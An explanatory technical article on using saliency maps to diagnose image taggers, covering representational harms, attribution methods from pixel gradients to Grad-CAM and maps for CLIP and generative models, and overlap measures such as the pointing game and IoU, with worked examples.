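# Saliency maps as a diagnostic for image tagging: overlap measures, inspection of salient regions, and their limits

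## What is image tagging, and what is a saliency map supposed to show about it?

Image tagging means attaching descriptive words, or tags, to a picture. A photograph from a ski slope might receive "snow", "woman", "snowboard" and "outdoors". Photo libraries and search engines use tags to find pictures by their content, and automatic image descriptions for blind and low-vision people rely on them. A model that applies tags is called a tagger. Most taggers compute a tag score for each word in their vocabulary and apply the word if its score is high enough.

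A saliency map is a grid of values laid over an image, each measuring how much that part of the image affects the score of one tag. Researchers have used these maps mainly on tags about people, to look for stereotyping and for reliance on context, meaning everything in the image other than the thing the tag names.

### Tagging and object recognition

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates tagging from the related task of object recognition. Object recognition aims to identify every object in an image. Tagging aims to identify what is salient, meaning worth mentioning, which can include actions, facial expressions and social groups as well as objects. Tags also mostly go to people, whereas a semi-autonomous car that detects an obstacle may brake without anyone reading the word "obstacle". Katzman and colleagues argue that this makes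 tagging ethically significant, because a tag expresses a view of who and what in a picture matters, and affects what its readers notice.

Definitions of tagging differ within computer vision. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as annotating an image with all its relevant labels, which is close to what Katzman and colleagues mean by object recognition. Microsoft lists tagging and object detection as separate features of its commercial image service, but its tags extend well beyond the main subject to furniture, tools and the setting. Whether a missing "handbag" tag counts as a mistake therefore depends on the definition. It is an error if tags should be complete, but may be right if they should cover only what is salient.

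Image taggers differ in what they mention. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, ran six commercial taggers on 597 studio portraits in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and holds a neutral pose. For one portrait of an Asian woman, Google's tagger returned little except parts of the head ("eyebrow", "cheek", "jaw"), while Clarifai's returned "joy", "pensive" and "serious". Imagga's output included "beard" and "handsome", and Microsoft's included "man" and "necktie". Comparing pictures with their tags can show that "necktie" is wrong, but not what in the photograph led the tagger to produce it. A saliency map is meant to help answer that question.

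### The taggers in use

Three kinds of model do this work in 2025 and 2026, and they arrive at a tag by different routes.

Multi-label networks are the established kind of image tagger. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys them and lists "image tagging" as an index term for the same task. Given an image and a fixed list of N labels, the network outputs a one for each label that it judges to apply and a zero for each of the others. Many of these networks are designed to use context. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a board, which is probably a snowboard in a snowy scene and more likely a skateboard in a street. But a network that relies on context also misses objects in unusual surroundings and reports absent objects when the things that usually appear with them are present.

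Image-text matching models do without a fixed list. The best known is CLIP, which places images and texts in one shared space of vectors. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LoCo*, set out the default procedure. An image encoder turns the picture into a vector v. A text encoder turns each tag name c, inside a short prompt, into a vector q_c. The tag score is the cosine similarity of the two:

score(c) = (v · q_c) / (‖v‖ ‖q_c‖)

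Anyone can add a tag by typing its name, with no retraining. But a single vector represents the whole picture, so the scores of right and wrong tags lie close together, and get closer as the scene becomes more crowded. LoCo scores small regions of the image separately and takes the highest regional score for each tag. These regional scores could be read as a map without further computation, but a high score in one place does not necessarily mean that the evidence is there, because Li and colleagues found that CLIP's regional features mix in information from unrelated parts of the picture.

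Generative vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary text, are the newest kind. Xie and colleagues tried one of them, the open model Qwen3-VL, on a street scene with three forms of prompt. An open question about what the image contained produced "van" and "banner", which were reasonable words but outside the required vocabulary. A list of candidates produced extra labels such as "bus". Separate yes-or-no questions, one for each word, come nearest to giving each tag its own score, but they missed a truck. Xie and colleagues attribute the extra labels to the fact that each word the model writes depends on the words before it, and where the visual evidence is weak the model falls back on words that commonly go together. A saliency map laid over the image cannot show the influence of an earlier word.

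This method is also accurate. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 common object categories, the smaller version of Qwen3-VL reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with 100 as the maximum) of 83 when asked yes-or-no questions. CLIP reached 63 and RAM++, another tagger, reached 73. But Qwen3-VL used more than 160 times as much GPU time as CLIP. Commercial services are still moving in this direction. Microsoft will retire its Image Analysis service on 25 September 2028. It directs customers who need classification without task-specific training to SigLIP, a CLIP-style model from Google, and suggests generative models for most other uses.

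### One picture and one tag

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes an example of what a saliency map can add. A captioning model describes a woman at a laptop as a man. (A captioning model writes a sentence instead of a set of tags, but the probability it computes for the word "man" serves the same purpose as a tag score.) The saliency map for the gender word concentrates on the laptop rather than the woman. Burns and colleagues infer that the laptop "presumably" led to the error.

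Their companion picture is perhaps more useful. The model gets the gender right, and the map again highlights an area away from the person. Accuracy figures would count this as a success, but the map gives a reason to expect errors when the surroundings change.

Turning such an impression into a measurement requires a record of where the person is, commonly either a bounding box, which is a rectangle drawn around an object, or a segmentation mask, which is the exact set of pixels that belong to it. The choice could decide the result for the laptop picture. A rectangle around a woman seated at a laptop may well include part of the machine, so a map centred on the keyboard would count as centred on the woman. Burns and colleagues used masks, which avoid this problem. Taggers are often trained without either boxes or masks. The training labels in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh,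 Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) state which things a picture contains but not where they are, so an investigator may have to obtain the boxes or masks separately.

Some tags, such as "outdoors" or "pensive", have no natural bounding box because it is hard to say which pixels they describe. If tagging covers actions, moods and settings, as Katzman and colleagues hold, then comparing saliency maps with boxes suits only part of a tagger's vocabulary, mainly the nouns for people and things.

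The term "saliency map" has a second meaning, which regularly causes confusion. In research on human vision, and in tools for cropping or compressing pictures, it refers to a map of where people look or are predicted to look. Researchers collect the data for these maps by recording volunteers' eye movements as they view pictures. The map for the tag "man" describes a model instead, and is calculated without any data about viewers. The two kinds of map could easily differ for the laptop photograph, since people would probably look at the woman's face early on, while the model's map peaks on the computer. The common phrase that a model is "looking at" the laptop obscures this difference. It means only that changes to that part of the picture would affect the score, or that the method used to make the map estimates that they would.

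### Saliency maps among the measures of fairness

Katzman and colleagues came to saliency maps through a survey of quantitative methods for judging whether taggers are fair to different social groups. They sort the methods into five families:

- Incidence-based methods check whether tags, images or pairings that someone has already identified as problematic occur at all, as when Google Photos applied "gorillas" to a picture of Black people.
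- Distribution-based methods compare how often tags or types of image occur, for example whether men receive more tags about professions and women more about appearance.
- Performance-based methods compare how accurately the tagger works for different groups.
- Perturbation-based methods change some aspect of a picture, such as a person's hair, and record whether the tags change with it.
- Internals-based methods examine the representations that the tagger computes between the picture and the tags.

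Saliency maps are one of the internals-based methods, along with tests of whether a tagger's internal features encode a social group that it should not use. Katzman and colleagues describe two uses for the maps. The quantitative use is to measure how much of an object's bounding box overlaps with the most salient region, meaning either the highest point of the map or all the places above a stated threshold. Investigators can average this overlap over thousands of pictures, but only for objects that somebody has boxed. The qualitative use is to look at what the most salient region depicts. This can reveal an object that nobody had in mind, such as a laptop, but the result depends on who looks.

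Either way, they write, a map can help explain the "reasoning" behind a tag. But a map directly shows only a set of places in the image, and inferring a reason from those places needs further support.

Katzman and colleagues are concerned with representational harms, which affect the standing of a social group rather than deny its members a job or a loan. For each of four such harms, they give an example of what an internals-based method might reveal.

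| Harm | What it consists of | What the method might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treating social groups as natural and fixed | The tagger's features encode gender although it has no gender tags to apply |
| Stereotyping | Spreading over-generalised beliefs about a group | The map for a wrong "man" tag falls on a truck |
| Demeaning | Suggesting that a group deserves less respect | The map for "janitor" falls on the facial features of a person of colour |
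| Erasing | Failing to recognise a group or what belongs to its identity | The map for "people" leaves out the wheelchair users in a group |

Katzman and colleagues present these examples as illustrations of how the methods "might be used", and did not run a tagger to obtain them.

These examples are only illustrations, but they differ in what a saliency map could reveal. In the truck example, the map lies outside the person, so a low overlap with the person's box would reveal the problem. In the janitor example, the map lies on the person, so the overlap could be high, and an investigator would notice the problem only by asking why a face should bear on an occupation. The problem in the wheelchair example is an absence, which an investigator will catch only by checking each member of the group separately. The example for reifying comes from a test of the tagger's features and involves no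 saliency map. A map would be of limited help with that harm, because the objection is to the belief that gender can be read from appearance, and showing that the map for a "woman" tag lies on a woman's face doesn't answer that objection.

Katzman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about all five families of measurements. Each can provide evidence about any of the four harms, but none is definitive, and an investigator should state which harm a measurement is meant to assess.

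They also say that saliency maps are typically computed from gradients, which measure how fast a score changes when something earlier in the calculation changes slightly. The four studies they cite use a wider range of methods. Burns and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which relies on gradients, and occlusion maps, which are made by covering one part of the image at a time. Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Right for the Right Reason*, displayed the strongest responses of a network's shared features, which belong to no single tag. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, used contrastive explanations, an optimisation method that searches for a minimal part of a face that is enough by itself to keep the gender label. Singh and colleagues used class activation maps, which combine a network's last feature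 maps using the weights that its final layer assigns to one label.

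## How is a saliency map computed for one tag?

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a tag's score with respect to each pixel of the image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed this gradient for class scores in convolutional networks, which analyse an image by sliding small filters across it. Their network chose one class for each image, but replacing the class score with a tag score requires no other change to the method.

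They start from a case that needs no gradient. If the score S were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weight on each pixel would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but for images very close to a given image I₀ it behaves roughly like one:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training relies on, gives w for all pixels at once. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and therefore three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest and ignore its sign:

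M(i, j) = max |w(i, j, k)| over the colour channels k

A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the tag score a lot. It does not measure how much of the present score comes from that pixel, or what would happen if the object there disappeared. Without the sign, the map also doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that ignoring the sign often gives clearer maps because the sign may depend on colour and lighting. For example, a dark ball on a bright background produces a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, even though the ball supports the tag in both pictures.

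### Noise in pixel gradients

Pixel-gradient maps are usually speckled, with bright dots in places that mean nothing to a human viewer. Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the gradient fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They took one image and shifted its pixel values gradually towards a second image that people could not tell apart from the first. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed significantly. A gradient computed at exactly one image is then partly an accident of that image. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n copies of the picture, each with different random noise added:

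M̂(I) = (1/n) Σ M(I + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues found that about 50 noisy copies of the image were enough, with noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. They judged this by eye because there was no correct map to compare with.

Some of the speckle comes from max-pooling, which many networks use to shrink their internal grids by keeping only the largest value in each small window. When the gradient passes back through this step, it reaches only the position that held the largest value, and its neighbours get zero. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced checkerboard patterns to this step. They found a similar effect in an untrained network, and much less of it after they replaced max-pooling with averaging.

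Filters that move two pixels at a time also leave a pattern in the gradient, as a small example in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) shows. Every pixel in the image equals 1, and the filter is a two-by-two square with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter multiplies each pixel by only one of these weights, so one pixel in every block of four gets a gradient of −1 and the other three get 1, although all the pixels are identical.

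Muzellec and colleagues also found that the gradient predicted small changes in the score almost as well after they removed its fine detail. This suggests most of the speckle is unnecessary. But *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats it as uncertain whether such noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

### Integrated gradients

Smoothing does little for a different problem, called saturation, in which a feature matters so much that slightly more of it makes no difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable:

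f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a function f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though f would be 0 if x were 0. A tagger that is already certain of "snowboard" could likewise have almost no gradient on the board itself.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, typically a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image and accumulates the gradients on the way:

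IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the tag score and i is one pixel value. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole rise in f. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

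The resulting pixel values add up to F(x) − F(x′), the image's score minus the baseline's, a property called completeness. If "snowboard" scores 0.9 on the photograph and 0 on a black image, the pixel values add up to 0.9. An investigator can then calculate how much of that 0.9 falls on the person and how much on the background. A plain gradient does not permit this, because its values do not add up to the score.

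But completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so methods can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, while Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics, assigns half to each. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from the baseline to the image also give complete maps. The original case for the straight line included claims of uniqueness, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that counterexamples to those claims have since appeared. They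 propose other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

The choice of baseline also affects the map. If a pixel equals the baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, so the pixel's value in the map is zero too, however much the tagger relies on it. With a black baseline, the map for "necktie" could leave out a pure black necktie.

### Class activation maps

Class activation maps stop short of the pixels, at the last feature maps of the network. A feature map is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern, perhaps fur or the rim of a wheel, appears at each place. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that sum each feature map fₖ over all positions (or average it, which differs only by a constant) and then add up the results with one weight wₖ per map. Since the order of addition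 makes no difference, the same score is also a sum over places:

S = Σₖ wₖ Σₓᵧ fₖ(x, y) = Σₓᵧ M(x, y), where M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

M is the class activation map. Each cell holds one location's contribution to the score, excluding any constant term. Enlarging the map to the size of the image shows where those contributions lie.

In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Maps for actions highlighted the tools: the toothbrush for "brushing teeth" and the chainsaw for "cutting trees". A map for an action tag can therefore highlight an area outside the person without being faulty.

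This method works only for networks whose final layers have the required structure. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from several well-known networks and retrained them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The resulting map describes the rebuilt network, so someone who wants to know why an existing tagger applied a tag needs a method that leaves the tagger unchanged.

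### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is that method for convolutional networks, and Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtain the weights from gradients instead of reading them off the final layer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A¹, A², ... of one layer, normally the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the tag score y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
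3. Average the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and set everything below zero to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image.

For the kind of network Zhou and colleagues used, the weights match those of the class activation map up to a constant factor.

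Step 4 removes evidence against the tag. Suppose two feature maps, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 2]], have weights of 0.5 and −0.25. Their weighted sum is [[2, 0], [0, −0.5]]. Step 4 sets the negative value to zero, so the finished map is [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. The pattern in the bottom right corner lowers the tag score, but on the map that corner looks the same as the two corners where neither feature map found anything.

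Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want the map to mark the tagged object, and without this step their maps sometimes spread to other objects. That reason is stronger for locating objects than for diagnosing a tagger. If a tagger lowers its score for "woman" whenever a truck is in view, its Grad-CAM map for "woman" will leave out the truck. Reversing the sign of the gradient recovers such regions. In the numerical example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map becomes [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]]. Selvaraju and colleagues call these maps counterfactual explanations, because removing what they highlight should make the model more confident of the tag.

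Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The last layer of VGG, a network that Selvaraju and colleagues used often, has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outlines in published pictures come from the enlargement in step 5. The 14 by 14 grid is adequate for a person in the foreground but poor for a necktie. Earlier layers may have finer grids, but their maps are less specific to the tag.

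In exchange, Grad-CAM separates tags better than pixel-level methods do, a trade-off that the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also describes. For a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a modified pixel gradient, gave nearly identical maps for the two animals, while Grad-CAM marked the correct animal for each. A tagger usually applies several tags to each picture, so a method that gave nearly the same map for every tag would be of little use.

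### Several tags, and tags that the tagger withholds

In a multi-label tagger, each tag score has its own gradient, so ten tags need ten backward passes and yield ten maps. These maps may overlap. For example, the maps for "snow" and "snowboard" may both cover the same slope.

Unlike a classifier that picks one winner, the network computes a score s for each tag and converts it into a separate probability, which is above one half when s is positive. Standard Grad-CAM maps whatever raises s, which explains why a tag was applied. When s is negative and the tagger withholds the tag, the map still shows the insufficient evidence for the tag and leaves out the reasons for withholding it.

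In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) solve this by taking the gradient of the absolute value |s|. They treat a yes-or-no output as equivalent to two competing classes, with score s for "yes" and −s for "no". The larger score is always |s|, so its gradient explains whichever answer the model gave. If s is negative in the example above, both weights change sign and the map becomes [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]], which shows the evidence for withholding the tag. Such a map would help explain why a tagger left out "people" for a group of wheelchair users.

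The switch from "yes" to "no" happens at s = 0, a probability of one half. If a tagger applies tags at probabilities of 0.3 and above, the method will sometimes map the evidence against a tag that the tagger applied. An average over many pictures will also combine maps of evidence for the tag with maps of evidence against it, unless the investigator separates them first.

For a caption, the investigator has to choose which output to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues note that y can be any output with a gradient, including a single word. Their captioning examples use the probability of the whole caption, and one map covers both the pizza and the man that the caption mentions. To make a map for one tag, the investigator has to use the output for a single word, as Burns and colleagues did with the gender word in the caption for their laptop picture.

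### Occlusion maps

It is also possible to make a map without any gradients, by covering part of the picture and running the tagger again. Zeiler and Fergus introduced this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). A patch of uniform colour moves across the image, and the value for each position p is the drop in the tag score:

O(p) = S(I) − S(I with patch p covered)

Covering part of the image measures the effect of a large change, whereas a gradient measures the effect of a tiny one, so saturation is less of a problem. The map's values are also signed, so if covering the truck raises the score for "woman", the map is negative there.

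The method is slow. Covering a 224 by 224 pixel image with side-by-side patches of 16 by 16 pixels requires 196 extra runs of the tagger, and overlapping patches require more. The method also misses the combined effect of regions. In a picture with two snowboards, covering either one may hardly change the score because the other remains, so both could appear unimportant on the map. Later methods such as RISE and LIME cover many random regions at once and estimate each region's importance from the resulting scores. Muzellec and colleagues say that methods of this kind need thousands of runs for a full explanation.

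A photograph with a blank square in it is also unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may fall for that reason alone.

Selvaraju and colleagues treated occlusion maps as the reference for faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the model actually computes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for class activation maps and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean that both maps rank places in the image in the same order. Even Grad-CAM's match was loose, so two investigators who chose different methods could easily get different maps for the same tag.

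### Maps for image-text matching models

Most current versions of CLIP use a transformer. It cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and repeatedly updates each token with information from the others. Attention weights determine how much each of the other tokens contributes to an update.

*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the older methods transfer badly to CLIP. CLIP's picture vector comes from an additional class token, which gathers information from the patches. The score does not depend on the patch tokens after the last layer, so the gradient with respect to them is zero. Applying Grad-CAM one layer earlier produces a map, but it highlights unrelated places. The image encoder's raw attention weights are no better. They concentrate on a few patches, and they are the same for every tag because they don't depend on the text.

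One can also compare each patch with the text directly, much as LoCo does with its regional scores. Zhao and colleagues object that a patch may match the text well even when the model did not use it to compute the final score.

Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, keeps the structure of Grad-CAM but applies it inside the attention layer. The value for patch i is

Hᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c)

where vᵢ_c is the information that the patch offers in channel c, w_c is the gradient of the image-text score with respect to that channel of the class token's attention output, and λᵢ is the similarity between the class token and the patch, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rescaled similarity replaces the real attention weight, which is close to zero for most patches. This gives fuller maps, but it also means that λᵢ is no longer the weight that the model applied.

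For one photograph of a person in the snow, the map for "holding" centred on the hands and the map for "standing" on the legs. The map for "standing" also included some sticks in the background, perhaps because CLIP associates upright sticks with standing too. To check the maps, Zhao and colleagues deleted pixels in the order given by each map. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell faster with Grad-ECLIP than with most of the other methods they compared.

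### Maps for generative models

For a generative vision-language model, the natural tag score is the logit, the number the model assigns to the tag word just before generating it. Researchers published several methods for computing saliency maps from this number in 2025 and 2026, but they disagree about what a good map should contain.

The most direct method is the logit lens. The model's last layer converts vectors into scores for words, and Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, apply it to the vector for each image patch to see how strongly that patch is associated with a word such as "cat". They observe that the vectors in current models can lose their connection with the patches they came from, so the map may put "cat" in the wrong place. They add a training objective to preserve this connection.

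Earlier words can also distort the map for the current word. In one caption from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the map for "fork" also highlights the plate because the model had already written "plate". Their method, TAM, makes a raw map for each word, combines the earlier words' maps in proportion to how closely each word relates to the current one, and subtracts the result from the current word's map. A filter then removes isolated bright cells. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) adopts TAM because older methods give noisy and unreliable maps when applied word by word to multimodal LLMs.

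The subtraction makes cleaner maps, but it could hide evidence of bias. Suppose a model writes "snow" and then "snowboard", and it relied on the snow for both. TAM would subtract some of the "snow" map from the "snowboard" map, removing part of the evidence of this shortcut. Li, Wang and colleagues evaluate TAM mainly by how well its maps match the masks of the named objects. They call this plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness, which they consider hard to test in these models because altering the picture also alters the text. A high plausibility score therefore does not rule out that the model used the wrong part of the picture.

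*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to compute how the logit of each word would respond to a change in the attention weights, at every layer and for every attention head (one of the many parallel attention calculations within a layer). It gives a weight of zero to heads that are more sensitive to text than to the image. The same comparison gives each word a number that indicates whether it depends more on the image or on the preceding text. For tagging, this number may be as useful as the map, since it can flag a tag that the model added because it commonly follows the previous one.

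In *WISH*, the newest of these methods, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) select the heads more strictly. They estimate how far a word's logit would fall if a head could no longer use the image, and keep only the heads with the largest effect. For the word "sheep" in one caption, that left 71 of 1,024 heads. Across six models and four datasets, they measured how strongly removing or restoring the highlighted pixels affected the predicted word. WISH beat both TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 comparisons.

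Wahba and colleagues also found that in the phrase "a horse", the map for "a" already highlights the horse. They present this as evidence that the model draws on the object before naming it, whereas TAM's evaluation treats highlights in the maps for such words as errors. If Wahba and colleagues are right, a map for the tag word alone may miss some of the evidence that led to the tag.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, who needed maps cheap enough to use in training, split the logit itself into parts. In a transformer, the vector that produces the next word is a sum: the initial vector, the outputs of the feed-forward blocks (the layers that process each token separately), and the information that the attention heads bring in from each earlier token. The last part separates by token. The direct contribution of token p to the logit of a tag word t is

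c_p = Σ over layers l and heads j of α_p · (W_O W_V h_p) · u_t

where h_p is the vector of token p as it enters the layer, α_p is the attention weight on it, W_V and W_O are the matrices through which the head passes it on, and u_t is the vector that converts the result into a score for t. (This leaves out a normalisation step.) Gong and colleagues take the contributions of the image tokens, set the negative ones to zero, and arrange the rest in a grid. Since the model already computes nearly all of these quantities when it writes the word, the map needs no further forward or backward pass.

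The decomposition resembles a class activation map, but it is incomplete. It leaves out the initial vector and the feed-forward blocks, which also affect the logit but whose share belongs to no particular token. It also leaves out influence that travels from a patch through another word. An image token may also carry information from other patches, which the image encoder mixed in earlier. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their maps "may not be the most faithful ones", though they did well in tests. On captions for COCO photographs, removing the 5% of pixels their maps ranked most salient reduced the likelihood of the model's own text to 71, compared with 84 for TAM, on a scale where the intact picture gives 100 and a blank one 0. When they restored the top 15% of pixels to a blank picture, TAM did better, with 24 against 14.

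### Closed commercial taggers

Almost all of these methods need access to the inside of the model. Muzellec and colleagues divide methods into white-box ones, which require the network's weights and gradients, and black-box ones, which require only its predictions. Grad-CAM lies between the two because it uses gradients only from the last layers. Commercial taggers, such as those Kyriakou and colleagues tested, run on the company's own servers. Customers send a picture and receive tags, but they cannot run a backward pass or read out feature maps or attention weights, so they can use only occlusion maps and related methods.

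EAGLE, the method from *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), is one candidate for closed generative models. It searches for the image regions that are sufficient or necessary for a chosen word, and estimates whether the word depends more on the image or on learned language patterns. Wahba and colleagues note that the number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions. The search also requires the word's probability, which a service may not disclose.

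With a commercial tagger, every covered copy of the picture is a separate request, so a detailed map may take hundreds or thousands of them. But each reply lists all the tags, so a single set of requests yields a map for every tag. If the service returns a score for each tag, an investigator can record gradual changes. If it just omits tags that fall below its threshold, the map can show only which patches made the tag disappear. It will miss any region where covering lowers the score but leaves it above the threshold.

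## How is the overlap between a map and a bounding box measured?

An overlap measure compares a saliency map with a hand-drawn region, usually a bounding box or segmentation mask around the tagged object, and returns a single number. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that most software toolkits for evaluating visual explanations focus on these measures.

Researchers designed most of these measures to compare saliency methods on a fixed model, counting a map as good if it falls on the object. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) states the assumption that a map for a label should highlight an area that overlaps the box a person drew for that label. Someone diagnosing a tagger uses the same formulas to evaluate the model instead, trusting the map and taking low overlap as a sign that the tagger relies on context. But low overlap can also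 come from a poor map. High overlap is ambiguous too, because a saliency method that favours the foreground whatever the model does will score well, as *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out.

One example can illustrate all the measures. Suppose a tagger applies "woman" to a picture of a woman near a laptop, and the Grad-CAM map for that tag has 4 by 4 cells whose values sum to 1. The woman's box covers the four cells in bold. The cell with the highest value, D3, lies on the laptop. The other eleven cells share a total of 0.30 equally, or about 0.027 each.

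| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.05** | **0.10** | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 2 | **0.10** | **0.20** | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

In the formulas below, M(p) is the value of the map at place p, B is the set of places inside the box, and |B| is the number of those places.

### The pointing game

The pointing game uses only the highest point of the map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). If the highest point lies inside the box, the picture counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. Over a collection of pictures,

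accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The example is a miss because D3 lies outside the box. It would still be a miss if the woman's best cell had 0.24 instead of 0.20, but a hit if it had 0.26. Since such a small difference can change the result, a single picture provides little information, and the measure is useful only as an average over many pictures.

Some software also counts near misses as hits. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* used the pointing game from the TorchRay software library, with its default tolerance of 15 pixels. The tolerance hardly matters for a person who fills the picture, but it widens the target for a 20-pixel-wide necktie to 50 pixels.

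### Measures that need a threshold

To use more of the map than its peak, an investigator can choose a threshold τ and keep every place that reaches it:

S = {p : M(p) ≥ τ}

S is then the most salient region, and there are three common ways to compare it with the box:

IoU = |S ∩ B| / |S ∪ B|

box coverage = |S ∩ B| / |B|

share of the salient region inside the box = |S ∩ B| / |S|

Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, is a general measure of how similar two sets are. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) uses it together with ground truth coverage, which is the share of the box that the salient region covers, and saliency coverage, which is the share of the salient region that lies inside the box. These two correspond to recall and precision, respectively.

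With a threshold of 0.125, half the maximum, only cells B2 and D3 remain in the example. One of them lies in the box, and the box and the two cells together cover five cells. The IoU is therefore 1/5 = 0.20, the box coverage is 1/4 = 0.25, and the share of the salient region inside the box is 1/2 = 0.50.

IoU alone can fail to show the difference that matters most for a diagnosis. It is 0.5 both when the salient region lies inside the box and fills half of it, and when the region contains the whole box and is twice its size. The tagger seems to rely on part of the object in the first case and on the object plus its surroundings in the second. The two coverage scores distinguish these cases. In one example from Boggust and colleagues, the salient region for a taxi includes the cab and the street, so box coverage is high. In another, only a dog's face is salient, so the share of the salient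 region inside the box is high. If all three scores are zero, the salient region lies entirely outside the box.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that IoU favours maps that cover a whole object, although a trained model may need only part of it. If a tagger recognised women by their faces, its saliency maps would have a low IoU with boxes around their whole bodies, even if it used nothing in the picture except the faces.

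Researchers who train models to locate objects from labels alone often reduce IoU further, to a pass or fail. They draw the tightest box around the largest connected part of S and count a success if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. This discards a lot of information, since an IoU of 49.9% and an IoU of 1% both count as failures, as *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes. On a collection of bird photographs, the paper contrasts a reported success rate of 98.45% with an IoU of only 73.12%.

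### Measures that use the whole map

Mass inside the box needs no threshold. It is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the box:

mass inside = Σ M(p) over places in B / Σ M(p) over all places

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced this measure as the "energy-based pointing game", and *SS-CAM* (2020) adopted the formula. In the example, the measure is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45.

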